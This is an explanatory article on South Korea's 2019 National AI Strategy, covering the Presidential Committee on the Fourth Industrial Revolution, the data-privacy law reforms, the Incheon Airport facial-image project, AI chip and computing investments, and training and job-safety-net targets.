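# South Korea's 2019 National AI Strategy and the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution

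## How the committee and the strategy came about

The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* was the country's first whole-of-government plan for AI. President Moon Jae-in's cabinet adopted it on 17 December 2019. The strategy consists of 100 tasks for the ministries and targets for 2030, which range from the amount of open data to the country's international rank in life satisfaction. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) drafted the strategy and led its execution. The Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PCFIR) was responsible for checking on the ministries. Moon's government had founded the committee in 2017 as an advisory and coordinating body of ministers and outside experts. The next government decided in 2022 to abolish it, as Kim reported in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution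 Committee Abolished After 5 Years*.

By late 2019 South Korea's main competitors already had AI plans. In the strategy, the South Korean government compared six of them, the earliest from China in July 2017 and the latest from Japan in March 2019. It also gave economic reasons for the strategy: weak exports, the trade conflict between the United States and China, Japanese export controls, and a population that had gone from "aging" to "aged" in 18 years, a change that took France 115 years. A government institute estimated that Korean AI technology was at 82% of the American level. But Korean firms held 58% of the world market for memory chips, and the country led the world in smartphone use. Moon wanted to apply AI first where the country was already strong, especially in manufacturing and semiconductors.

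### The committee and its powers

"Fourth industrial revolution" refers to the changes that AI, big data and fast networks are supposed to bring, following those brought by steam, electricity and the computer. The phrase spread after the World Economic Forum at Davos adopted it in January 2016. That December, South Korean ministries issued a master plan for an "intelligent information society", and the new government later set up the committee to carry out such plans. The strategy says the committee was established in November 2017, but other accounts say it was launched that August.

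*Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* (2025), the entry on the government's 2017 plan in the OECD's database of national AI policies, lists the committee as the central body for coordinating policy. The committee did this mainly at plenary meetings, where all the members reviewed and approved policies. In June 2018, for example, it approved the government's strategy for the data industry, as Choi recounted in *The 'Data Highway' Mentioned by Moon Takes One and a Half Years*. Its approval carried limited weight. The committee had neither "powers as strong as an administrative agency" nor the president as its chair, and the opinion piece *Expand — not dismantle — the committee* called for both when the committee faced abolition in 2022.

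Chang Byung-gyu, who holds a doctorate in computer science and founded the company behind the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, chaired the committee for its first two terms, until early 2020. His successor, Yoon Sung-ro, was a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University. Yoon's term began on 14 February 2020 and was to last one year, according to Ryu's *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair*.

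Outsiders also made up most of the membership, at least by March 2020. The committee that started work that month had 20 private experts and six government members who sat by virtue of their office, as Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*. But the ministries kept their budgets and their control over regulation.

The committee held its 15th plenary meeting on 28 April 2020, having averaged roughly one every two months since its founding. It also made recommendations to the government. Until that spring it did so only once a year, according to Bu in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response*.

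### The hackathon on personal data

The committee also used a less common tool, the regulatory hackathon, in which it brought opposing parties together to negotiate a change in regulation. One hackathon in 2018 dealt with the use of personal data.

Companies wanted to run big-data analyses on personal records, but the Personal Information Protection Act restricted this. Guidelines meant to ease the problem made it worse, because civic groups, including the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, responded by filing criminal complaints with prosecutors against the companies and agencies involved. According to GISWatch's *Korea, Republic of*, a country report in a civil-society series on internet policy, the government then tried negotiation. Industry, civic groups, academics and officials met twice and reached what GISWatch describes as broad agreements.

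The committee's position, as the trade site Block Media reported it, rested on a division of personal data into three kinds:

- real-name data, which would stay out of bounds for big-data analysis;
- pseudonymous data, in which something like a code takes the place of the name;
- anonymous data, which no longer leads back to a person.

Companies, public organizations and academic institutes could analyze the second and third kinds. Companies were mostly interested in the pseudonymous kind because they can still link such records to one another, which is also why it worries privacy advocates.

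The committee could not put any of this into law, but it could recommend that the National Assembly loosen the act, and the bills that followed drew on the hackathon. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) studied four data bills (on personal information, information networks, credit information and location data) and traced them to the consensus reached there. It added that industry and civic groups gave different accounts of what they had agreed to. The dispute continued, and in December 2019 the law firm Shin & Kim was still warning clients that civic groups opposed the use of big data, in *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019). The Assembly passed three of the bills, known as the "three data acts", in January 2020.

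So the committee's strength was bringing opponents together for talks and passing the results to those with the power to decide. This method suited a single contested law. The AI strategy had to be a plan that about twenty ministries would fill with their own projects, and the government used a different process to draw it up.

### From the first consultations to the cabinet

According to the South Korean government's own account of the drafting, in Annex 2 of the strategy, the ministry began consulting private-sector experts in June 2019, about 150 people on 13 occasions. The companies named include Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telecom operators SKT and KT, the internet firms Naver and Kakao, and several smaller AI and data companies. Academics and public research institutes also took part. The account mentions no trade unions or civic groups, but it gives only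 examples of participants, so some may have attended. At the hackathon, by contrast, critics of data use had been one of the parties.

In September a second strand of work began under the office of the president's adviser for science and technology. Three ministries discussed education, the response to changes in jobs and society, and the country's competitiveness in AI. The ministry meanwhile worked through possible policies with 19 other ministries and agencies, including the finance ministry, the defense ministry and the Patent Office. It also gained a new bureau for AI policy, headed by a director general.

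Drafting had been under way for almost five months when Moon publicly promised a national AI strategy by the end of the year. He did so on 28 October 2019 at DEVIEW, the country's largest conference for AI developers. His speech, the Presidential Initiative for AI, contained four promises.

Moon first promised developers room to experiment. He wanted to move to negative-list regulation, in which everything is allowed unless a rule forbids it, and summed this up as "approve first, regulate later". Universities would be free to open new majors in high-tech fields, professors could also hold company posts, and the government would work with the National Assembly to pass the three data bills by the end of the year. Second, he promised to help companies make money from AI. He announced 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, which he called a 50% increase (the amounts in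 the strategy, 1,158.9 billion won for 2019 and 1,710 billion for 2020, give just under 48%), along with open public data, more cloud computing and early investment in AI chips. Third, everyone from job seekers in their twenties to pensioners would have the chance to learn about AI. Fourth, the government would use AI itself, starting with services in fields such as the environment, disasters, safety and defense.

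The strategy, released seven weeks later, included most of these measures as numbered tasks, even the "AI Olympics", which Moon had described as a festival of ideas and technologies. Jobs and ethics make up one of the strategy's three areas, although Moon had only promised them "special attention" in a single sentence near the end of the speech. The employment part more likely came from the working group on jobs and social change, which had been meeting since September, than from the speech.

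The government published parts of the program before the full strategy, with a plan for digital government on 29 October, the day after the speech, and one for training specialists on 11 November. The economic ministers discussed the full strategy at the Economic Vitality Action Meeting on 11 December, and the cabinet adopted it on 17 December.

### What part the committee played

Annex 2 does not mention the committee, though it credits the ministry, the science adviser's office, 19 other ministries and agencies, five public institutes and more than a dozen companies, and identifies by number the two meetings that finalized the text. It would be odd for such a detailed account to leave out a formal role for the committee. The omission is more noticeable because the data strategy of June 2018 did go before the committee for approval.

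Annex 1, which lists the 100 tasks and the ministries responsible for each, does not assign any of them to the committee either. This means little by itself, because a coordinating body would not normally run a project to automate 5G networks or forecast fine dust. But the annex does show that much of the work went to the ministry, which is named in 40 of the 100 entries, alone or with others. Several more entries are assigned to "whole ministries".

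The OECD database's entry on the *Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* does name the ministry and the committee together as responsible for developing and implementing the national AI strategy. But South Korea's contact point submitted that information in July 2025, on a form about the 2017 plan, and it is weaker evidence than an account that the drafters published with the strategy. The committee also influenced the strategy indirectly. In his speech, Moon credited it with choosing data, networks and AI (officially abbreviated as "DNA") as the three industries to support, and that choice shaped the budgets on which the strategy built. He did not mention the committee elsewhere in the speech or refer to its recommendations to the government.

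A draft could still have come before a plenary meeting in the autumn of 2019, since the committee met often and ministries had seats on it. But neither Annex 2 nor Bu's report on the committee's April 2020 review of its first two terms mentions such a meeting. In that review, the committee claimed credit for the consensus behind the data acts, but Bu reports no similar claim about the AI strategy. The available evidence suggests that the ministry and the president's office made the strategy, and that the committee was given its role when the text was finished. Under the heading "Governance", the drafters turned it into an AI committee for the whole of government and put it in charge of inspecting the results.

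### The 100 tasks and the 455 trillion won

The slogan on the strategy's cover is "Toward AI World Leader, beyond IT". Under it the South Korean government set out three areas, nine strategies and 100 tasks. A count of the entries in Annex 1 confirms the round number and shows how the tasks fall:

| Area | Strategy | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI ecosystem (27) | Data, computing power and regional clusters | 13 |
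| | AI technology, including chips | 7 |
| | Regulation and law | 2 |
| | Start-ups | 5 |
| Use of AI (60) | Specialists and public education | 21 |
| | AI across all industries | 23 |
| | Digital government | 16 |
| People-centered AI (13) | Job safety net | 9 |
| | Prevention of misuse, and AI ethics | 4 |

Six in ten tasks concern the use of AI in schools, factories, farms, hospitals, barracks and public offices. The number of tasks in an area is a poor guide to its importance, because the tasks differ enormously in size. One of the two tasks under regulation and law is to write framework legislation for AI and reorganize the law of every sector around it. Another task is to recommend places where people can spend their culture vouchers, and another is a written survey on subcontracting among software companies. The list was probably compiled from what each ministry had to offer and sorted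 under common headings afterwards. It was also hard to oversee, because a completed survey and a completed legal code would each count as one task out of a hundred.

The goals for 2030 are just as mixed. A ministry could meet some of them directly, such as opening 45,000 kinds of big data, up from 1,500 in 2019. Others are positions in international rankings, where AI policy could be at most one of many causes of improvement. The government wanted South Korea to rise from 10th to third in the digital competitiveness ranking of IMD, a Swiss business school. It also wanted the country to rise from around 30th to the top ten in the OECD's comparison of quality of life, and from 31st to the top five in life satisfaction.

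The goals include the strategy's best-known number, an economic effect of AI of "up to 455 trillion won". The source note lists only McKinsey, the consulting firm, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research institute. The goals page doesn't give the title, year or method of the underlying work. It also doesn't specify whether the sum is an annual gain or a total over the decade, or what it is measured against. The label refers to the effect of AI, which differs from the effect of the strategy because companies would have adopted a good deal of AI without any plan.

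Ten days after the cabinet meeting, Shin & Kim told clients that the plans, if implemented, would help generate "upwards of" 455 trillion won (about 389 billion US dollars) by 2030. The government had given that figure as an upper limit, and had been forecasting the effect of the technology rather than the return on its policy.

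## Data, computing power and AI chips

Twenty of the strategy's 100 tasks concern data, computing power and technology, including chips. The South Korean government believed that companies and individuals had too little data and that small companies could not afford powerful computers. In July 2019 its task force on manufacturing had looked into why smart factories did not analyze their data. The most common reason, at 30.3%, was the difficulty of building the infrastructure.

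### Opening data to developers

To increase the supply of data, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety planned to open all the data of public institutions by 2021, raising the number of datasets from 55,000 in 2019 to 140,000. The Ministry of Science and ICT planned to open the data on ten big data platforms launched in 2019 and recruit more private organizations to supply data. It wanted the platforms to have 7,500 datasets in 2022, five times as many as in 2019, and 45,000 in 2030. A short table and years of traffic records could each count as one dataset, so the ministry could have reached these targets with little data that developers wanted.

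The ministry also planned to produce data for training AI and release it through AI Hub, a government platform that also offers computing power. The ministry aimed for 200 million items of 75 kinds by 2022, including recordings of Korean speech, images of letters, X-rays and video for self-driving cars. To help users find existing data, the government wanted to combine its catalog of public data with a new catalog of private data in 2021.

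Data alone does little for a company that has no one to work with it. The ministry already ran a data voucher program, which paid for buying or processing data, and planned to add an AI voucher in 2020. The AI voucher works in four steps:

1. The program identifies a company that needs AI.
2. It matches the company with a supplier.
3. The supplier develops a solution, and the program issues a voucher for it.
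4. The program verifies that the company is using the solution and then pays the fee.

One payment therefore supports two companies. The user gets a product fitted to its business, and the supplier gets a customer. The check before payment gives the supplier a reason to deliver a product that works, but it only confirms that the company used the product, not that the company made money from it.

Public data did not open as fully as the government had promised for 2021. In November 2025 a later government announced another plan to open it, with a task force to amend the laws that hindered this, including tax and statistics laws. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Opening Public Data for AI Training... Task Force to Launch This Year*, companies were using only about 2% of the AI-related public data. Son Dongkyun, the official in charge of coordinating regulation, said that only 2.3% of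 public institutions had reported opening data in the previous year, and that opening it often took more than a year. Neither percentage measures the number of datasets opened, so the interior ministry may still have reached 140,000.

The newspaper's explanation suggests that the number was the wrong target. Little of the open data was of high value for training AI, and developers often had to clean even that before using it. Officials were also reluctant to release data because they feared legal consequences. The new plan included guidelines on when officials are immune from liability, and a list of 100 high-value datasets that the government would choose based on companies' requests.

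### The three data acts

The most valuable data is often about people, and the government could not open it without changing the law. The three data acts missed Moon's deadline of the end of 2019. Oh's *'Data 3 Acts' Passed by National Assembly... Boosting Personal Information Utilization* reports that the bills got through committee in December but stalled for more than a month in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee because the parties fought over the budget and other bills. The Assembly passed them on 9 January 2020. The new rules on personal and credit information took effect on 5 August, according to Lee & Ko's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act*.

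The revised Personal Information Protection Act adopted the division into personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data that the committee's hackathon had produced. Anonymous data now falls outside the act. Companies can process pseudonymous data without consent for statistics, research and public records. The lawyers Kang and Kim (2020), in *Recent major amendments to three South Korean data privacy laws*, describe two further changes:

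- A company may use even ordinary personal data without consent if the use is "reasonably related" to the purpose for which it collected the data. It has to consider whether this would infringe the person's rights and whether the data is secure.
- Two organizations may combine their datasets, but only through a specialized agency. Under the draft decree they would have to analyze the combined data on the agency's premises, and could take it away only if the head of the agency approved.

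The revised Credit Information Act gave financial companies a clear legal basis for analyzing pseudonymous data. The personal data rules in the third act, on information networks, moved to the Personal Information Protection Act. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, took over most of the enforcement that several agencies had shared. Companies that mistakenly treat personal data as pseudonymous risk fines of up to 3% of annual turnover.

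Civic groups objected most strongly to the word "research". Jinbonet, one of these groups, explained in its GISWatch country report, *Data protection in the age of big data* (2019), that participants in the hackathon had agreed on the three kinds of data but not on what companies could do with pseudonymous data. This helps to explain why industry and civic groups later disagreed about what they had agreed to.

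The bill defined scientific research as research that applies scientific methods. Jinbonet called this close to a tautology, since a company would only have to describe its project as research to use the data and pass it on. It wanted to limit the exception to research that adds to public knowledge through published results. It also objected that recipients could keep pseudonymous data indefinitely, and that the prime minister would still have authority over part of the regulator's work. The definition stayed in the act, which still counts "privately funded research" as scientific, according to the translation on the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* page.

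The government replied that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows further use of personal data for scientific research. That comparison is only partly right. Jinbonet pointed out that the GDPR requires researchers to use anonymous data where that is enough, and restricts people's rights only where the research would otherwise be impossible. The Korean bill contained neither condition. On the day the acts passed, the interior ministry said companies could now use "safely processed data that cannot identify specific individuals" for industrial research, as Shin & Kim (2020) told their clients.

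The ministry's assurance that the data could not identify anyone was also open to doubt. Six days after the vote, Jeong, in *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse"*, reported a warning from Choi, chair of the National Human Rights Commission. She said that every South Korean has a resident registration number, which could let companies re-identify people once they combined their datasets.

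This concern had a precedent. Between 2011 and 2014, a pharmaceutical information center sold the details of 4.7 billion prescriptions to the Korean branch of the data company IMS Health. IMS Health argued that the records were no longer personal data because the registration numbers were encrypted, but Latanya Sweeney and Ji Su Yoo of Harvard University showed that anyone could easily decrypt them. The revised acts punish deliberate re-identification, but the penalty only helps if someone notices the violation.

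Companies made the opposite complaint, telling regulators and members of Kang and Kim's profession that the conditions for "reasonably related" use and for combined datasets were too strict. A later bill goes much further in the companies' favor and would let them train AI on raw, identifiable personal data without consent. Civic groups were making a last attempt to stop the bill when MLex published *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*.

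### Faces from Incheon Airport

As one of the strategy's data tasks, the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Science and ICT were developing an AI system between 2019 and 2022 to identify and track travelers at the airport. The Ministry of Justice held what the strategy describes as 90 million facial data, which companies would use to develop algorithms. They would work in a separate, secure space because the data was too sensitive to publish.

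The system was supposed to recognize travelers without a passport scan and detect threatening situations in advance. The automated gates already in use compared a traveler's face with the passport photograph, a one-to-one comparison. The new system would make a one-to-many comparison, searching the whole database for a match to a face from a camera. The Ministry of Justice installed 88 cameras around the immigration area in 2020 alone, and the plan was for 400.

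The public learned the details in October 2021 from documents that the two ministries had given to Park Joo-min, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party. According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021), the Ministry of Justice passed the images to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which passed them to private companies, along with each person's nationality, gender and age. There were two groups of images:

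| People shown | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | about 120 million | Immigration screening; 100 million for training, 20 million for testing |
| South Koreans | about 57.6 million | Applications to use the automated gates |

These add up to almost twice the strategy's figure of 90 million, which is probably a count of people. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice had more than 200 million photographs of about 90 million foreigners. If the figure refers to them, the strategy did not mention the South Koreans.

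It is less clear how much control the companies had over the images. Hankyoreh wrote that the government "handed over" the images, while Lee, Kim and Park (2025) wrote in *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* that the images "became accessible" to the companies. The second description would fit the secure space promised in the strategy.

No one had asked the travelers for consent. The Ministry of Justice said it had consulted a law firm and concluded that the project fell within the purpose for which it had collected the images. Chang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, knew of almost no precedent abroad for giving companies real immigration data without notice or consent. Civic groups called for an end to the project, and the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (2022) reported that they asked the state auditor early that year to examine it. The government had mentioned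 the project in a June 2019 press release, which did not give the scope of the data or name the developers. Hankyoreh's account does not mention the committee.

The privacy regulator investigated from December 2021 to April 2022 and found the project "generally legitimate". According to Lee and colleagues, it reasoned roughly that a photograph of a face is ordinary personal information, but the features software extracts from it are biometric and therefore "sensitive". An organization may process sensitive information only with consent or if another law requires or permits it. The regulator found such a law in the Immigration Act, which covers biometric data at the border and allows machines to carry out inspections. Since the act's purpose is safe border control, the regulator held that training a border-control system served the same purpose.

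The regulator then had to decide whether the companies were third parties that had been given the data or contractors entrusted with processing it. South Korean law distinguishes between the two, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2016 that a third party has its own interest in the data, beyond its fee. The regulator decided that the companies were contractors, and fined the Ministry of Justice 1 million won (about 700 US dollars) for failing to disclose who they were and what they were doing.

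The weakest step relies on the Immigration Act. Hankyoreh reported that the act does not let the ministry collect or store facial images of South Koreans during screening, and that it had these images only because people had signed up for the automated gates. The constitution allows the state to restrict rights only by law, and Lee and colleagues argue that more severe restrictions require more specific laws. A broad mandate for border control does not mention training facial recognition on the faces of everyone who passes. They also criticize the privacy act for not defining what counts as permission under another law.

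The state could rely on its own statute and on the companies' status as contractors, so it did not need the new rules on pseudonymous data. The parties had argued over those rules for two years, but the regulator's main reasoning did not use them.

Public criticism had ended the project a year early, in December 2021, and the data was gone by the following March, before the regulator finished. Travelers had brought constitutional complaints, but the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed them on 26 February 2026 without ruling on the substance, so whether the project was constitutional remains undecided. The court found that the complainants no longer had an interest to protect and that a repetition was unlikely because the justice minister had no plans for a similar project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric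 Data*.

### Computing power

AI Hub also lent out computing power, measured in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). In 2019 it supported 200 institutions with 20 teraflops each, or 4,000 in total. For 2020 the ministry planned to support 800 institutions with 10 to 40 teraflops each, depending on their needs, or 8,000 to 32,000 in total. The ministry was mainly trying to reach more users, since it planned to support four times as many institutions but give none of them more than twice the 2019 amount.

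The larger project was an AI cluster in Gwangju, a city in the southwest, with a budget of 393.9 billion won for 2020 to 2024. Its centerpiece was a data center with "world-class computing resources". The government wanted the cluster to bring together research, start-ups and the region's main industries, including cars, energy and healthcare. Start-ups would build prototypes with the cluster's computers and data, then test them in a demonstration center before going to market. The government also promised a strategy in 2020 for similar clusters elsewhere, partly to spread growth more evenly across the country.

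In July 2025 the ministry announced a much larger purchase. It would spend about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 high-performance GPUs, the processors on which developers train most large AI models. Three South Korean companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, would house them. The OECD's database summarizes this purchase alongside its entry for a research investment plan, *정부R&D 20조원 시대의 정부R&D 중장기 투자전략*. It also describes a smaller program for which the Ministry of SMEs and Startups secured 264 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for small companies to use for free, 64 for manufacturing and 200 for start-ups.

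The 13,000 GPUs cost about 112 million won each. Together they cost 3.7 times the entire five-year budget of the Gwangju cluster, which included buildings, research and start-up support. In 2019 the government wanted to give hundreds of institutions enough computing power for modest projects, whereas in 2025 it wanted to train large models within the country and depend less on computing from abroad. Its 2026 AI action plan, presented in December 2025, calls for more data centers with advanced GPUs.

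### Chips that compute in memory

The chip program was the strategy's largest investment in AI technology. In an ordinary computer, the processor is separate from the memory and must fetch numbers from it for each calculation, then usually write the result back. AI models use enormous quantities of numbers, so the processor spends much of its time waiting, and moving the data uses a great deal of power. In processing-in-memory (PIM), the memory chip does some of the calculation itself, so less data has to move. The government compared this to the brain, which does not separate storage from processing.

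PIM suited South Korea because its companies already led in memory chips, whereas in ordinary AI processors they would have had to catch up with foreign designers. The risk was that customers might not adopt it. Programmers write software for processors, and a memory chip that calculates is useful only if the software can use it. The government seems to have recognized this problem, since it wanted to replace many small semiconductor projects with large ones that developed the chip, the software and the whole system together.

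The budget for next-generation AI chips in general was 1,009.6 billion won for 2020 to 2029, of which the Ministry of Science and ICT would provide 488 billion and the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy 521.6 billion. It covered chip designs that calculate faster, new devices that use less power, and the equipment and processes for manufacturing at very small dimensions. The Ministry of Science and ICT confirmed the amount in its 2020 work plan, as reported by Lee (2020), in *[Ministry of Science and ICT Report] Training 1,000 AI Professionals*. Lee also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world market for such chips would reach about 15.8 billion dollars by 2022.

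The government's goal for 2029 was to have chips that were 25 times as fast and used a thousandth of the power. It did not specify which chip it was comparing them with, so it would be hard to establish in 2029 whether the program had met the goal. The power target is also ambiguous. If a chip does 25 times as many calculations per second while drawing a thousandth of the power, each calculation takes 1/25,000 of the energy. If "power consumption" means the energy for a given calculation, the improvement is a factor of 1,000. Both would be remarkable, but they are very different engineering goals.

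The program would cost about 100 billion won a year on average. The GPU purchase of 2025 alone cost about 45% more than the program's whole ten-year budget for developing South Korean chips. The state had not given up on domestic chips, however. The action plan also provides for data centers with South Korean AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*.

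### The technology gap and the digital ranking

The government expected the chips, together with more AI research, to bring South Korea's AI technology to 90% of the American level in 2022 and 95% in 2030. It also wanted to fund research in new ways. In one, several teams would start on the same problem and an interim evaluation would eliminate some of them. In another, teams would compete to solve a social problem, and the winner would receive money for further work.

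Official estimates for the preceding years made 95% seem achievable. South Korea had risen from 73.9% of the American level in 2016 to 81.6% in 2018, almost four points a year, and needed only about two points a year to reach 90% by 2022. China rose faster, from 71.8% to 88.1% in the same two years, and overtook South Korea. Because the measure is relative to the United States, South Korea had to improve faster than the United States to raise its score.

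South Korea's goal of third place in IMD's digital competitiveness ranking depended partly on how other countries performed. The government also set targets for one component it could influence directly, the regulatory environment, in which the country ranked 26th. It aimed to reach the top ten in that component by 2022 and the top five by 2030, mainly by moving to negative-list regulation.

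## AI training and job protection

The South Korean government expected AI to cause a shortage of AI specialists and of jobs for people who did repetitive work. Thirty of the strategy's 100 tasks deal with these problems, 21 through training and education and nine through a safety net for workers.

### The shortage and the training targets

The South Korean government took its estimate of the shortage from a 2018 forecast by the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), a public institute. SPRi expected demand for AI specialists to exceed supply by 9,986 people between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 7,268 would need a master's degree or a doctorate.

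SPRi had a much higher forecast of the shortage by the time the cabinet adopted the strategy. *인공지능 시대의 인재 육성* (이, 2019), presented at the institute's conference that October, put demand for 2019 to 2023 at 28,447 people and supply at 3,105, a gap of 25,342. Annual supply hardly rises, from 604 people in 2019 to 640 in 2023, because the number of software graduates had been growing by only 0.6% a year. Demand more than triples, roughly in step with the expected growth of the South Korean AI market. The forecast gap therefore depends on the market growing rapidly and universities carrying on as before. For 2019 to 2022 alone, the gap is about 16,800 people, well above the government's figure for a period one year longer.

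In 2019 the country was training about 300 AI specialists a year. The government set these annual targets:

| | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Top specialists, who develop new models and algorithms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Professionals, who build AI platforms and systems | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A 2018 plan had aimed to train a total of 5,000 people by 2022: 1,400 advanced specialists and 3,600 people who would combine AI with another field. The new target was 5,000 people every year. Even that would have covered only three quarters of the shortage SPRi later forecast for 2022, and the government's AI chip program would add to the demand.

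### Universities and the Innovation Academy

Moon had promised universities more freedom in high-tech fields, and the strategy set out specific changes. Universities could use vacant student places to open or expand AI departments, for 100 to 300 students a year. National universities outside the capital region could admit more students if there was demand for new departments. The government hoped that allowing professors to hold company posts would bring experts from companies into teaching. The Ministry of Education was solely or jointly responsible for 16 of the 21 training and education tasks.

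The Ministry of Science and ICT began funding AI graduate schools before the strategy. The first five could admit 270 students a year, according to 이's slides: 60 each at KAIST and Sungkyunkwan University, and 50 each at Korea University, POSTECH and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. The ministry promised the first three up to 19 billion won each over as many as ten years. Under the strategy, a university no longer had to open a whole AI department to take part, but could instead offer a joint course, a track for regional industry or a center within the university.

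The Innovation Academy offered faster training, without a degree. It opened in Seoul in December 2019 as 42 Seoul, with room for 500 students a year.

A month later the ministry announced that it would train about 1,000 experts in 2020, according to *Training 1,000 AI Professionals... Establishing a 300 Billion Won AI-Dedicated Fund* (Lee, 2020). It expected about 500 people at AI graduate schools and 750 at Innovation Academies, a total of about 1,250, which exceeds the announced figure. The ministry was probably counting people who started a course, because few students who entered a master's program in 2020 could have finished it that year. Choi Ki-young, the science minister, said the country needed "a small elite group" first, which is hard to reconcile with a target of four professionals for every top specialist.

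### AI in schools

South Korean pupils had 51 hours of compulsory software lessons in 2019, 17 in elementary school and 34 in middle school. The government compared this with Israel, where middle schools alone taught 180 hours. It planned to revise the curriculum by 2022, adding playful lessons for the youngest children and more compulsory hours for older ones. The Ministry of Education's December 2022 curriculum doubled the minimum to 34 hours in elementary school and 68 in middle school.

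High school students could choose how much AI and software to study. The government planned 34 public high schools that would combine AI with other subjects and 31 that would focus on software, all starting in 2020, and ten AI high schools in Seoul by 2024. To supply teachers for the new lessons, it wanted to add AI to the qualifications for elementary school teachers and to the courses at colleges of education. Some schools lacked basic equipment, so one of the 100 tasks was to install fast wireless internet in at least four classrooms of every elementary and middle school.

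### Graduates without jobs, specialists abroad

South Korea now has ten AI graduate schools, twice as many as in early 2020. The government has also supported AI convergence programs at nine universities since 2022, and in 2026 it selected 15 more graduate schools to work on problems from industry. *AI대학원 성과, 취업률로 재단?* (김, 2026) reports that 660 people graduated from the AI graduate schools in 2025. The government had wanted 1,000 top specialists a year by 2022. Three years later, the schools built to train them were producing only two thirds of that number, but other university programs also train such specialists, so the total may have reached the target.

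Of the 660 graduates, 220 had no job. The figures come from the ministry through Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker who called for closer links between the schools and employers. A third is a high share for a field in which the government had expected a severe shortage, but it is similar to the share among all new PhDs. 서울신문's *박사까지 공부시켰는데…” 신규 박사 3명 중 1명 ‘백수’* (2026) reports that 33.3% of the 10,498 people who received a doctorate in 2025 had no job, the first time the figure had exceeded 30%. The two groups differ, since the AI figure includes people with master's degrees, but an AI degree does not seem to have given graduates much protection from a weak job market.

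The schools object to being judged by employment. Lee Ji-hyeong, a Sungkyunkwan professor who heads their association, told 김 that they exist to produce researchers, and that papers and technology should count as well. The AI graduate school at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, counted 53 papers at international conferences and 24 patents or patent applications by June 2026. Some graduates also wait for the position they want, so a count on graduation day overstates the problem. But the government had justified the expansion with a shortage of staff, which papers don't reduce. More worrying for the policy, Lee also said that companies were increasingly interested in AI but were not hiring new people to match, partly because generative AI had taken over some of the coding.

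About 16% of AI specialists who have worked in South Korea now work abroad, according to 이 (2026) in *더 큰 연구 무대·보상 찾아 해외로…한국 AI 인재 유출 비상*. More than seven in ten people in their twenties who work in South Korea with a graduate degree in science or engineering are considering a job abroad within three years. They want better pay and better conditions for research and their careers. The 16% is the firmer number because it counts people who have already moved. Moves abroad have also risen sharply among graduates of the state-funded programs, according to 이데일리's *정부가 키운 AI 석·박사 3명 중 1명 미취업…해외 이동도 늘어* (2026).

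At the same time, South Korean companies want more AI staff. This shortage can coexist with unemployment if companies want experience that new graduates don't have, and the Bank of Korea suspects such a mismatch. In September 2026 it reported that demand for expertise and experience had grown faster than supply, that companies in and around Seoul felt the shortage more than those elsewhere, and that wages there showed signs of rising. 홍 (2026), in *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개⋯신입사원 몫은 줄었다*, adds that the bank blamed universities for still focusing on accumulating knowledge.

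In *Science and tech institutes see record applicants amid growing demand*, Lee (2026) reports that early applications in 2026 to the four science and technology institutes passed 30,000 for the first time. More places and applicants would close the kind of gap SPRi forecast, but they do little about a shortage of experienced people.

### The job safety net

For workers whose jobs might disappear, the government planned both income support and retraining:

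| Measure | Before | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | 50% of average pay for up to 8 months | 60% for up to 9 months |
| Allowance for low-income job seekers | New scheme | 500,000 won a month for 6 months |
| New-technology courses, as a share of vocational training | 4% (2019) | 15% (2022) |
| High-tech courses at the polytechnics | 11% (2019) | 25% (2022) |
| Training card | 2 to 3 million won, valid for 1 year (unemployed) or 3 years (employees) | 3 to 5 million won, valid for 5 years |

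The government also wanted to extend employment insurance to artists and to contractors who are formally self-employed but depend on a company for their work. In the longer run, it would insure people as individuals instead of as employees. It argued that AI would multiply irregular forms of work, which insurance built around a regular employer does not cover.

The job-seeking allowance was part of a new National Employment System, which the government wanted to expand to 600,000 people by 2022. Job seekers qualified for the main part of the scheme if they earned less than 50% of the median income, or less than 120% if they were between 18 and 34. They had to look for work in return for the allowance. Other groups, including North Korean defectors and people who had moved to the country through marriage, could receive training and help looking for work.

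Three of the nine job tasks are general welfare reforms: the wider insurance, the higher unemployment benefit and the National Employment System. None of their rules depended on whether a worker had lost a job to AI, so a shipyard worker laid off for lack of orders would have received the same benefit. The government dated the benefit reform to 2019, and would have had reason to carry out all three reforms without AI. The training card is a borderline case because it was open to almost everyone and covered many occupations, but the government planned to add courses on AI basics.

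The other five tasks have more to do with technology. The labor ministry would train 3,600 vocational teachers a year in fields such as AI and build a job platform that used AI to match applicants with employers. It would also teach more new technology and put more training online. The online training platform had already opened in October 2019. The Ministry of Science and ICT would expand its Innovation Squares, which offered practical courses, from one location to four.

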